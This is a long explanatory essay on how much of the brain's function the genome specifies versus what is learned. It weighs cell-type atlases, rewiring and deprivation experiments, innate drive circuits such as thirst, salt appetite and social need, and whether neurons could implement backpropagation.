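Even if the brainstem and hypothalamus take up much of the specification, the reward function may not be its largest item. Chen and Macosko treat the steering subsystem as an animal's reward function, but their main example is swallowing, and they also list breathing and arousal among its tasks. An engineer would reproduce swallowing by writing a fixed routine into `build`, and that routine wouldn't need to signal to the cortex that anything was good or bad. The census therefore supports the view that innate circuits take up a large share of the specification, but it doesn't show how much of that share goes to rewards and how much to hardwired behaviour.

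Dividing it up would require finding out what each cell type does. Researchers have tied some types to drives such as thirst, but Langlieb and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of the types they identified remain largely unstudied.

The count for the cortex may also be too low, because much of its variation is gradual. Yao and colleagues found that the mix of cell types shifts so smoothly across the cortex that they couldn't use it to mark the borders between areas. Clustering cells by genes that are on in one group and off in another tends to merge cells that differ only by degree. Two cortical areas could then receive the same cluster labels even though the genome gives them somewhat different starting conditions.

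A smooth gradient can take little information to specify, since a few numbers can fix its direction and steepness. The hidden variation could still matter a great deal for what the cortex learns if it sets how fast synapses change or how far connections reach. It's less likely to produce anything like 50,000 different learning algorithms, which would presumably require more cellular differences between patches of cortex than the atlases show.

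The atlases otherwise reveal little about learning rules, since the same rule could operate in a hundred cell types or differ between two synapses on one cell. They reveal almost nothing about developmental timing because they used adult mice, 56 days old in Langlieb and colleagues' study and between 50 and 71 days old in Yao and colleagues'. Two brains with the same adult cell types could have matured in a different order.

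## Experiments on newborn, deprived and rewired brains

To find out how well a brain region works before it has learned anything, which a count of adult cell types can't show, researchers test newborns, raise animals without some ordinary experience, or route one sense's signals to the part of the brain that normally handles another. Most of these experiments concern the cortex, where opinions differ most.

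### The learning-from-scratch hypothesis

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes says that a brain region learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He thinks this is true of everything in what he calls the learning subsystem, including the cortex, perhaps with minor exceptions. He compares such regions to a memory system, which is valuable but doesn't help an animal that has nothing to recall yet.

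The genome can still specify such a region's learning rule, architecture and timing. In the training-program comparison, `build` can have any complexity, as long as the starting weights it gives these regions are no more useful than random ones. The hypothesis therefore rules out one version of the architecture answer, in which the newborn cortex already has working skills such as recognising faces. On this hypothesis, any skill an animal has before learning must come from the steering subsystem.

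A circuit that changes with experience may still be largely innate. For example, mice have a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes them more aggressive the more fights they win. Experience may adjust only one number in this circuit, in effect a tally of victories, while the rest is innate.

Byrnes argues that neurons receiving signals from granule cells, the brain's smallest neurons, have to learn how to use them. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many ways. He thinks that chance determines which granule cell connects to which nearby input, partly because genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If so, no fixed set of connections further along would suit every animal, and the receiving neurons have to learn which combinations are useful. The argument is good where the mixing is random, but Byrnes only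 infers the randomness in mammals, and not all areas of the cortex have a layer of granule cells.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch, since they hold that the mind has specialised innate modules. So would people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", who compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained to produce useful behaviours, which learning only refines. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly endorses the hypothesis. Byrnes finds it hard to say which view is more common, because few neuroscientists pose the question explicitly.

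A direct test would be to silence the cortex of an animal that had not yet learned anything and see whether its behaviour got worse, but the best-known experiments are less direct.

### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets, whose thalamic fibres had not yet grown into the developing cortex. The team cut the nerve fibres that carry signals from the ears to the thalamus, and fibres from the eyes grew in their place. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that the surgery left the route from thalamus to cortex unchanged, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes.

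In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges of a particular orientation, and neighbouring neurons usually prefer similar ones. Patches for all the orientations meet at points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found this arrangement in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. Individual neurons were as selective as those in the visual cortex of normal ferrets, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre instead of 4.5.

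The wiring inside the auditory cortex had changed too. When the team injected a tracer at one spot, it labelled about 12 separate patches of connected cells in rewired auditory cortex, the same number as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex. Nobody had operated on these connections, so the change in input must have altered their growth.

Sur's laboratory then tested whether the animals could use the rewired cortex to see. It rewired only one hemisphere, leaving the other to process light normally. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test. The ferrets learned to go left when their normal hemisphere received a light and right when they heard a sound. The experimenters then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere alone. The ferrets went left, whereas they would have gone right if they had experienced the light as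 a sound.

The ferrets relied on their rewired auditory cortex to detect light, according to Makin and Krakauer's *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). Destroying the ordinary visual part of the thalamus barely affected their performance. Destroying the rewired cortex made them much worse at detecting light, but not sound. With the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

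This result is strong evidence that cortical areas do not have fixed programs for particular senses. It fits a learning rule that works on any input, combined with an architecture that determines which inputs go where. But Makin and Krakauer, who deny that brain areas ever take on truly new functions, point out that detecting a light is an easy task. No one tested whether the ferrets used their new orientation map. Auditory and visual cortex may share an innate circuit that does something useful with either kind of signal. If so, the result supports a shared architecture more than a shared learning rule. The altered connections show that activity partly shaped the circuit, but not how much of the edge detection was learned.

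Two other findings complicate the comparison with normal ferrets. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* traces visual inputs to the auditory cortex in animals that had no surgery. These inputs are probably too weak to explain the new maps, since Sharma and colleagues detected no visual activity in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets with the same imaging method. The rewired animals' deafness may matter more. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, damaged the hearing of three young ferrets without rerouting any fibres. In adulthood, 72% of the neurons recorded in their core auditory cortex responded to touch, compared with 1% in hearing ferrets. Hearing loss may therefore partly explain why the rewired cortex responds to another sense.

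### Cortical uniformity

The ferret results are often taken to support cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Byrnes is confident that the hypothesis is basically right and, like Chen and Macosko, treats the differences between areas as adjustments to a shared algorithm. He also notes that the cortex changes gradually from regions with three layers of cells to regions with six. Useful intermediates could exist between two versions of the same algorithm, but not between unrelated algorithms, such as one for sorting lists and one for solving logic puzzles.

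He infers from the cortex's uniformity that it learns from scratch. The adult cortex handles vision, language and planning, and he thinks one algorithm could do all that only if different areas learned different things. However, two copies of the same neural network can start with different pretrained weights. Evolution could likewise have given each area different built-in content while keeping the algorithm the same everywhere. The genome's small size limits the amount of such content but doesn't rule it out.

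Areas of the cortex differ chemically before birth. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, describe how concentration gradients of certain gene-regulating proteins, including Emx2 and Pax6, fix the positions of the visual, auditory and motor areas in the developing cortex. Other molecules, called ephrins, set the axes of the map within each area. Altering the genes for these molecules distorts the maps. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes the early cortex as a layered sheet with common features throughout, on which the gradients mark out regions. Neural activity then helps form the finer structures typical of each area.

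These gradients are good evidence for innate architecture but weaker evidence against uniformity, because a chemical that guides incoming fibres to the right place needn't change what the cortex does with their signals. Showing that two areas run different algorithms would require giving them the same inputs and training signals and finding that they still learned differently. The ferret experiment comes closest, but the rewired cortex's less orderly map could reflect either a different algorithm or a poorer visual signal.

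Makin and Krakauer describe a less flexible cortex, based on research on mouse whiskers. Each whisker has its own patch of cortex, called a barrel. After a stroke destroyed one barrel, neurons in the neighbouring barrels did not switch to the whisker that had lost its patch. Neurons already tuned to that whisker did respond more strongly, but only if the experimenters plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on it. A change in a brain map therefore does not necessarily mean a change of function. But the mice had developed normally before the stroke, and a cortex that learned from scratch could also be hard to reassign once it had learned.

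### Monkeys raised without faces

Humans and macaques have small patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. These patches look like good candidates for innate modules because they appear in much the same places in every individual and because faces matter a great deal to social animals.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques without letting them see any faces. Their keepers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys, but the three could still hear and smell them. They also had toys, furry surrogate mothers and several play sessions a day, so they did not lack company. The team scanned the brains of these three monkeys and four normally raised ones as they looked at pictures.

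By 200 days of age, the normal monkeys had four or five clear face patches. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face responses or none. Their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places, and the volume of cortex that responded to hands averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normal monkeys. Their maps of visual space were also normal. Because the deficit was specific to faces, general neglect or poor vision is unlikely to have caused it.

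Other patches form for things the brain can't have evolved specifically to recognize. Arcaro and Livingstone report that young monkeys trained to distinguish written symbols developed patches for them in consistent locations. They report the same for Pokémon characters in children who spent long hours playing the video game, and for text in people who learned to read.

An innate map of visual space may explain why the patches form in consistent locations. Neurons that represent the centre of gaze respond to small regions, so they tend to prefer short, curved contours, while those that represent the edges of vision tend to prefer long, straight ones. Monkeys look directly at faces, which have many curves, so face patches form in the central part of the map and scene patches form in the outer part. On this account, the genome supplies an architecture and a general learning rule, and doesn't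 need to contain a description of a face.

The experiment included only three deprived animals, and it can't by itself show whether face patches never formed or formed and then withered. Arcaro and colleagues allow for both. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* makes the first more likely. It followed four normally raised infants, two of them from the age of ten days, and found that face patches emerged only after birth. But brain scans average over many neurons, and other researchers have recorded individual face-selective neurons in macaques only five and a half weeks old, long before patches appear in scans.

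Results from adults born blind are harder to interpret. Parts of their temporal lobe respond differently to different categories, including faces, perceived through other senses. An innate module would explain this, but so would decades of learning through touch and hearing.

A face-selective neuron in an animal that had never seen a face wouldn't prove that the genome specifies faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition network after removing every picture that contained a face. Some of its units still became selective for faces, though less so than units in a network trained on all the pictures. Features learned from other objects were evidently enough to distinguish faces from those objects.

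### What newborns look at

Within hours or days of birth, human babies look longer at a simple drawing of a face than at the same drawing upside down. In *Cortex Is Cortex*, Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade suggest a simpler explanation than innate knowledge of faces. Babies also prefer patterns of dots with more dots in the upper half, even when these don't resemble a face. A drawing of a face fits this preference because it has two eyes above one mouth.

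The source may be the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that turns the eyes toward conspicuous things and responds more strongly to the upper half of the visual field. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that subcortical circuits guide a baby's first looks at faces and the cortex takes over later. Livingstone and colleagues accept this sequence but reject the idea that the subcortical circuits contain a template of a face. Most of the evidence is behavioural and doesn't show which circuit is responsible, so the brainstem explanation remains an inference.

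Either version would fit Byrnes's division of the brain. An engineer could reproduce the bias by adding a small reflex to `build`. The reflex would change `data`, because a baby that keeps looking at faces gives its cortex thousands of examples to learn from. A simple innate reflex can therefore have a large effect on what the cortex learns, even if it isn't a reward.

Experiments on deprived monkeys have given conflicting results about whether a preference for faces needs experience. According to the review *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques that had seen no faces for several months still preferred pictures of human and monkey faces. After seeing the faces of only one species, they came to prefer that species' faces. The review also cites a study of three-week-old rhesus macaques that points to a crude innate representation of faces. By contrast, the monkeys in Arcaro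 and colleagues' experiment looked at hands more than faces. Differences in species, age and test pictures may explain the conflicting results. An early preference for faces might also fade if the animal never sees a face and hands bring it everything it needs.

Chicks allow tighter control because they can see and walk when they hatch. Experimenters can hatch them in darkness and choose the first thing they see. Chicks that have never seen a face tend to approach face-like patterns, which suggests an innate bias. They learn which particular object to follow through imprinting, which suggests a learning rule with an early sensitive period. The egg also prevents most visual learning before the test, though the embryo could still learn from activity generated by its own brain. However, birds lack a six-layered cortex, so a chick's abilities are weak evidence about whether a mammal's cortex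 is useful before it learns.

In brain scans of babies three to six months old, regions that are face-selective in adults respond more to films of faces than to films of scenes, as Arcaro and Livingstone recount. The scans showed no such preference for faces over objects. Some researchers think the face regions are already present but immature. Arcaro and Livingstone think the regions are responding to simpler features, such as curves, or to movement in a particular part of the visual field.

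In 2018, Lindsey Powell, Heather Kosakowski and Rebecca Saxe proposed a competing account, in which connections to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area that deals with social information, predispose certain regions to process faces. This would give innate architecture a larger role, since the genome would have to specify a link between particular visual and social areas. Livingstone and colleagues reply that, in macaques, face patches have weaker connections to the medial prefrontal cortex than the surrounding cortex does.

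Scans at three months can't settle the dispute because the babies have already had so much visual experience. Byrnes estimates that they have been awake for about 4 million seconds. Newborns have had much less visual experience, but their behaviour can be hard to interpret. For decades researchers have disagreed about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. Babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music, so the apparent imitation may be a general reaction to anything interesting.

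### Critical periods and retinal waves

The effect of an experience can depend on when it happens. If one of a kitten's eyes stays closed for several weeks early in life, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and the closed eye sees poorly after it reopens. The same closure in an adult cat has little effect. This early stage is called a critical period, which is a sensitive period with especially clear limits.

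Monkeys and cats have alternating bands of visual cortex in which one eye or the other dominates. Sharma and colleagues note that these bands can form without any input from the retina. Experience, including the closure of an eye, changes the size of the bands but leaves the map of visual space largely intact.

Eye-closure experiments alone are ambiguous evidence for developmental timing. An adult's cortex might resist change because it has already learned a great deal, much as a trained neural network with a low error changes little with further training. Experiments on inhibitory neurons help separate the two explanations. Mice that release too little of the inhibitory chemical GABA don't enter the critical period at the usual age, but a drug that strengthens GABA's effect can start it, even in adulthood. So the brain's readiness to change depends partly on the state of these neurons, not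 only on how much the animal has seen.

Later in development, inhibitory circuits also help to end the critical period. Makin and Krakauer list these circuits and synaptic pruning among the brakes that later restrain plasticity. These effects favour the view that the genome specifies developmental timing, though it doesn't set a fixed end date, since raising animals in darkness can keep the period open for longer. Human synapses mature unusually slowly, which could lengthen critical periods in people.

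Complex abilities may have critical periods too. The monkeys raised without faces never developed normal face patches, even after they began living with other monkeys. *Psychophysical assessment of face perception deficits in adults with amblyopia* recounts that losing vision in one eye early in life can leave people with lasting difficulty judging facial features and the spacing between them. Neither result isolates the effect of timing, because early deprivation also changes what an individual looks at and practises later.

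A developing animal generates some of its own training data in the retina, where neighbouring cells fire together in bursts that spread like waves. The timing of this activity indicates which cells are neighbours, so a Hebbian rule can use it to strengthen their connections to the same target. Molecular gradients lay down a rough map, and the waves refine it. The genome therefore needs to specify a circuit that makes waves, when the waves occur and a learning rule, but doesn't need to list the target of every fibre.

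It's harder to show that the pattern of the waves matters. If blocking the waves blurs the map, the brain might have needed their pattern, or just enough activity to keep its connections healthy. Sharma and colleagues raised the same objection to experiments that deprive animals of vision, and rewired the ferrets partly to avoid it. A convincing test would change the waves' pattern while keeping the amount of firing the same.

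The waves also make it hard to interpret an orderly visual map in a newborn. Chemical gradients might have built most of it, or the cortex might have learned much of it from the waves in the womb, which Byrnes would count as learning from scratch. If the cortex of an animal that had never seen a face preferred faces to other round, top-heavy patterns, learning from the waves would be a much poorer explanation, because they can reveal which retinal cells are neighbours but don't form the pattern of eyes and a mouth.

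## Experiments on innate drives and reward circuits

If the cortex has to learn most of its content, something has to direct that learning toward what the animal needs. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem does this, and researchers can now switch some of that subsystem's circuits on and off in living animals.

### Reward prediction error

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, each situation (or state) has a value. The value is an estimate of the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The reward prediction error, δ, measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the estimate:

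δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received, V(s) is the value of the state the animal leaves, V(s′) is the value of the state it enters, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a rat leaves a state worth 8, gets a sip of juice worth 2, and enters a state worth 5. If γ is 0.9, the error is 2 + 4.5 − 8 = −1.5. The outcome was slightly worse than predicted, so the program lowers V(s) by a fraction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) falls from 8 to 7.85.

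Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys fit this formula well. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the burst came at the signal instead, and firing dipped if no juice followed. The match is only partial, because some dopamine neurons also respond to novel or painful events, or to the animal's own movements.

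The formula also takes r as given, whereas a brain has to compute it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution, activity in their dopamine neurons fell below its baseline. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced peaks in activity even larger than those previously seen for sugar. So r depends on the state of the body as well as on the taste, and the circuit that combines the two is part of the reward function.

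### Neurons for thirst and company

Thirst starts partly in the subfornical organ, a small structure that can sense how concentrated the blood is because it lacks the usual barrier between blood and brain. In 2015, Yuki Oka and colleagues reported two groups of neurons there with opposite effects on drinking. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* treats such results as evidence of an innate circuit that starts and stops drinking. Optogenetics lets researchers make a chosen group of neurons sensitive to light and then activate them with a flash. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023), stimulating one genetically defined group in the subfornical organ makes mice drink immediately. The stimulation seems unpleasant, since mice learn to avoid it.

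The thirst circuit has built-in exceptions. Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression*, recount their earlier finding that inhibitory neurons suppress the thirst neurons when an animal lacks sodium. This makes sense because drinking plain water would dilute the animal's remaining sodium. A programmer would write this exception as an extra condition in `reward`, while the brain implements it with additional cell types and connections.

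The need for company has a similar circuit. Liu, Rahman and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, 2025). The longer the isolation, the more time the mice spent interacting when they met again, and an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus, and found one group of neurons that was active during isolation and fell silent at reunion, and a separate group that became active at reunion.

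When the team used light to activate the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided a chamber in which the light came on, so the neurons' activity was probably unpleasant. Inhibiting the neurons in isolated mice reduced the rebound in social contact.

The drive's strength is partly heritable. All six mouse strains the team tested sought more contact after isolation, but some much more than others. After three days alone, a highly sensitive strain and a moderately sensitive one had similar numbers of active isolation neurons, but the neurons were more active in the highly sensitive strain. Mice of that strain go blind, but blindness didn't cause their strong response to isolation, since mice of the same strain with restored vision behaved the same way.

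The evidence in humans is more anecdotal. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair or shame, or become extremely generous. An electrode can also excite fibres passing through the area, so these cases are weaker evidence than experiments on identified cells.

### The salt experiment

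An innate need can change an animal's response to a learned cue before the animal has ever satisfied that need. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed this in 12 rats that had never been severely short of salt. A tube in each rat's mouth let the experimenters deliver liquids that the rat would have refused to drink.

During training, a metal lever slid out of the wall while a sound played. Then a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, entered the rat's mouth. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquid arrived regardless of what the rat did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

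One night, the team injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, it presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, although salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them. They liked the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable. When their sodium levels returned to normal, the rats lost interest in the salt lever.

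A learner that stores only a value for each cue wouldn't behave this way. Suppose training has left the salt lever with a value of −5. The injection doesn't change this stored number. When the lever appears and no liquid follows, the prediction error is 0 + 0 − (−5) = +5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value rises to −4.5. More presentations would bring it closer to zero but never above it, so the rats might gradually have stopped avoiding the lever but would have had no reason to approach it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, infer that the rats had stored what the lever predicted, not only how bad it was, and that their brains recomputed its value from their current need.

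Robinson and Berridge describe the change using an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Without the term for later rewards, it is:

value now = r + log κ

In this equation, r is the value learned in training, and κ represents the brain's current state. When κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −5 and κ rises to 1,000, the value becomes about +1.9. If the same κ applied to every cue, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to about 6.9, but the rats ignored that lever. So κ must apply only to salt, and some part of the brain has to identify which cues predict salt.

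The result also complicates the standard account of dopamine, in which it signals only errors relative to stored values. On that account, the reappearance of a hated cue should not have excited dopamine neurons. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. In the midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons, Fos was more than 450% above normal when salt-deprived rats saw the lever. Deprivation alone produced no significant rise there. But the groups were small, and Fos in the area doesn't show whether the active cells released dopamine.

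The rats evidently inherited something equivalent to the rule "when sodium is low, salt is good", because they had no chance to learn it from a severe deficiency. But Byrnes (2024) points out in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that they may occasionally have been slightly short of salt, and that their ordinary food was probably a little salty. They could have learned the rule from those mild cases and applied it to the severe one. He thinks this is less likely than an innate rule but worth testing.

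### How a drive could reach a learned concept

An innate drive for salt is easy to specify because taste receptors detect salt. No receptor detects a friend or a rival, and the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will represent one. Those neurons acquire their meaning through learning and presumably differ from person to person. In *Asterisk*, Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The feeling is probably innate, but genes can't specify the concept of a scientist.

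Byrnes's solution relies on what he calls Thought Assessors, learned predictors that each forecast one innate reaction, like the one that would link the word "spider" to a flinch. Marblestone illustrates the idea with laughter, and the process would go roughly like this:

1. A circuit in the hypothalamus detects a mild sign of danger, such as tickling, with no sign of serious trouble, and triggers laughter.
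2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many cortical neurons and uses them to predict the laughter. At first, its predictions are useless.
3. Each time the child laughs, or doesn't, the innate circuit supplies the right answer. Inputs that helped the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.
4. Meanwhile, the cortex learns to recognise a particular playmate. If the neurons that represent the playmate are often active just before laughter, they become strong inputs to the Thought Assessor.
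5. The sight or thought of the playmate is then enough to activate the prediction. It reaches the steering subsystem, whose fixed rules can respond with a reward.
6. Another Thought Assessor learns to predict rewards in general. It makes a plan such as visiting the playmate attractive, even when the visit is days away.

The crude sign of a rival might be a bite or a threatening posture, and the reaction might be defensive. Besides the detector and the reaction, the genome would need to specify only a learning rule and the connections into and out of the Thought Assessor. In the training program, the detector and the fixed rules belong to `reward`, the connections to `build`, and the learning rule, which improves predictions, to `update`.

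The salt experiment's results fit this model if one Thought Assessor predicts the taste of salt. That Thought Assessor would respond to the lever in the same way before and after the injection. Only the steering subsystem's reaction to the prediction would change, from "bad" to "good".

### Evidence for and against Thought Assessors

In a similar experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes describes, the rats didn't adjust to a new need. While hungry, they learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever.

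Byrnes thinks the delay explains the difference. The salt arrived the moment the cue ended, while the sugar water came only after the rat had pressed the lever, walked to a dispenser and opened its flap. On his account, predictions of specific reactions fade over even a few seconds or steps, while predictions of general reward extend much further ahead. But general reward predictions come from past experience, and the rats had never drunk sugar water while thirsty.

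Another of Balleine's findings supports this explanation. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. The smell of food at the flap could also explain this difference, but a follow-up experiment in 1995 again found that first-hand experience mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

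These results fit Byrnes's account but aren't a strong test of it, because he allows that salt and sugar water might differ for reasons unrelated to delay. His account could therefore accommodate either outcome, and neither would give it much support. In a 2026 update, he said he had oversimplified how quickly specific predictions fade, at least in people. He also considers such experiments an indirect way to learn how the brain works, and would rather stimulate neurons or trace the connections between them.

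In the fruit fly, about 20 types of dopamine neuron serve separate compartments of the mushroom body. They respond to combinations of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, outside cues. Because the signals are separate, each compartment can learn what the same smell predicts for a different purpose, whereas a single prediction error could teach the fly only whether the smell is good or bad overall. Marblestone sees this as an ancient form of training many predictors at once. The wiring fits that idea, but it doesn't show that mammals have hundreds of such predictors.

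In songbirds, a learned memory can become part of a reward signal. A young bird memorises the song of an older one, then practises thousands of times. According to Marblestone, some of its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. These error signals are weaker when the bird sings to a potential mate. The genome can't contain the tutor's song, so the reward must depend on a comparison with something the bird learned. An engineer could write an innate rule such as "match the stored song" in `reward` and leave the song itself to `data`.

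Liu and colleagues' mice may offer a mammalian example. The reunion neurons responded much more to a familiar cagemate than to an unfamiliar female. Since no genome can specify which mice will share a cage, learned recognition probably reaches the hypothalamus somehow. However, the mice may also have touched each other differently in the two encounters. Touch was essential for satisfying the need for company, and it's the sort of crude cue that Byrnes's account requires.

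Marblestone also cites a computer model that uses crude cues to learn more sophisticated concepts. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed that infants have an innate detector for one object setting another in motion. The object that starts the motion is often a hand, so the detector can label hands for a learning system. Adults usually look at what their hands are doing, so the system can then learn to tell where a person is looking. The model shows that short innate instructions could lead to a long series of learned concepts. It concerns perception, though, and doesn't explain why a friend's smile feels good.

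Innate reactions are well established, and so is the fact that learned cues can trigger them. It is still conjecture that Thought Assessors lie mainly in the striatum and nearby areas, that there are hundreds of them, and that pride and shame work through them. Marblestone finds the theory promising but concedes that its biology and algorithms aren't fully worked out. He thinks testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects.

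### Crosses between deer mice

The experiments so far show that innate drives exist, but not how much of the genome it takes to change one. Breeding experiments partly measure this. Hopi Hoekstra's laboratory at Harvard crossed deer mice, which dig short burrows, with the related oldfield mice, which dig long ones with an escape tunnel. By comparing the hybrids' burrows with their DNA, the team found three regions of the genome that affected the length of the entrance tunnel and one that affected whether the mouse dug an escape tunnel.

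Parental care also differs between the two species, and oldfield fathers in particular do much more of it. In a second cross, the laboratory found 12 genomic regions that affected parental behaviour, eight of which had different effects in males and females. One region affected nest building and contained the gene for the hormone vasopressin. Giving mice vasopressin reduced their nest building without changing the rest of their parental care.

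So evolution can alter one part of an innate behaviour through a few genetic changes. But these crosses measure genetic differences between two species, not the information needed to specify digging or parenting. The counts are also minimums, because each region contains many genes and regions with small effects would have escaped detection.

### Direct commands and learning without reward

Some of these circuits may control behaviour directly instead of training the rest of the brain. A mouse that drinks as soon as a light activates its thirst neurons might be carrying out an innate motor program, which would count as architecture. The mice that avoided the light are better evidence of a training signal, because they had to learn to avoid it.

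When Liu and colleagues used light to activate the isolation neurons before a reunion, the mice sought more contact even after the light was switched off, and longer activation had a larger effect. If the neurons directly triggered social contact, the effect would presumably have ended with the light. The neurons more likely create a lasting need, though that need could still lead to social contact through innate connections.

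Animals also learn a lot without any reward. In experiments going back to the 1960s, rats found salt when they didn't need it. When the experimenters later induced a salt appetite, the rats returned to the places or worked the levers they associated with salt. Some drank an almond or banana solution that had once contained salt but no longer did. In a 1960 experiment that Byrnes describes, rats explored a corridor leading to an empty box. The experimenters then placed them directly in the box, which now held food, and the next time the rats were in the corridor, they ran to the box.

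These rats must have learned where things were before they had a reason to care. If most cortical learning is like this, the reward function affects how the brain uses its model of the world more than how it builds that model. A drive can still affect such learning by changing what the animal encounters, as a newborn's bias toward face-like patterns may do.

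## Backpropagation and three-factor rules as theories of brain learning

A missed reward or a wrong prediction shows that something in the brain should change, but it doesn't show which of the brain's hundred trillion synapses to change. The credit assignment problem is to work out which synapses to change, in which direction and by how much. If humans mainly inherit a good learning rule, that rule has to solve this problem using only the signals that physically reach each synapse. Engineers solve it with backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, which computes how much each connection contributed to the error. Researchers have long disputed whether the brain does anything similar.

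### Backpropagation in a network with four weights

A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. It has one input x, two hidden neurons (neurons that are neither inputs nor outputs) and one output y. The input reaches hidden neuron j through a synapse of strength w_j, and that neuron acts on the output through a synapse of strength v_j:

h_j = w_j x

y = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2

If the output should have been t, the error is e = t − y, and training tries to reduce the loss L = ½e². The effect of w_j on the loss is the product of the effects along the path from w_j to the output. A small increase in w_j raises h_j at a rate of x, an increase in h_j raises y at a rate of v_j, and an increase in y changes the loss at a rate of −e. This gives

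∂L/∂v_j = −e h_j

∂L/∂w_j = −e v_j x

Backpropagation moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step:

Δv_j = η e h_j

Δw_j = η e v_j x

Suppose the input is 1, both input weights are 0.5, and the output weights are 2 and −1. Both hidden neurons have an activity of 0.5, and the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the target is 1, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, w_1 rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.1, while w_2 falls by 0.05 because the second neuron pushes the output down. Both output weights rise by 0.025. With the new weights, the output is about 0.78, so one update reduces the error from 0.5 to about 0.22.

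Real neurons don't respond in proportion to their input, so the update for w_j would also include the slope of the neuron's response. In a deeper network, the error passes back through one layer of weights after another.

### Why neurons can't easily do this

The main obstacle is the v_j in the update for w_j. The synapse onto a hidden neuron has to change in proportion to the strength of that neuron's output synapse. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, recount that Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, also transport molecules back toward the cell body, but far too slowly to keep up with neural activity. A separate return pathway could carry the errors, but its synapses would need exactly the same strengths as the forward ones.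 Brain areas often connect in both directions, but researchers doubt that the connections match so precisely.

The brain would also need a way to represent negative errors, because firing rates can't be negative. A neuron could signal a negative error by firing below its background rate, as dopamine neurons do when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Alternatively, separate groups of neurons could carry positive and negative errors.

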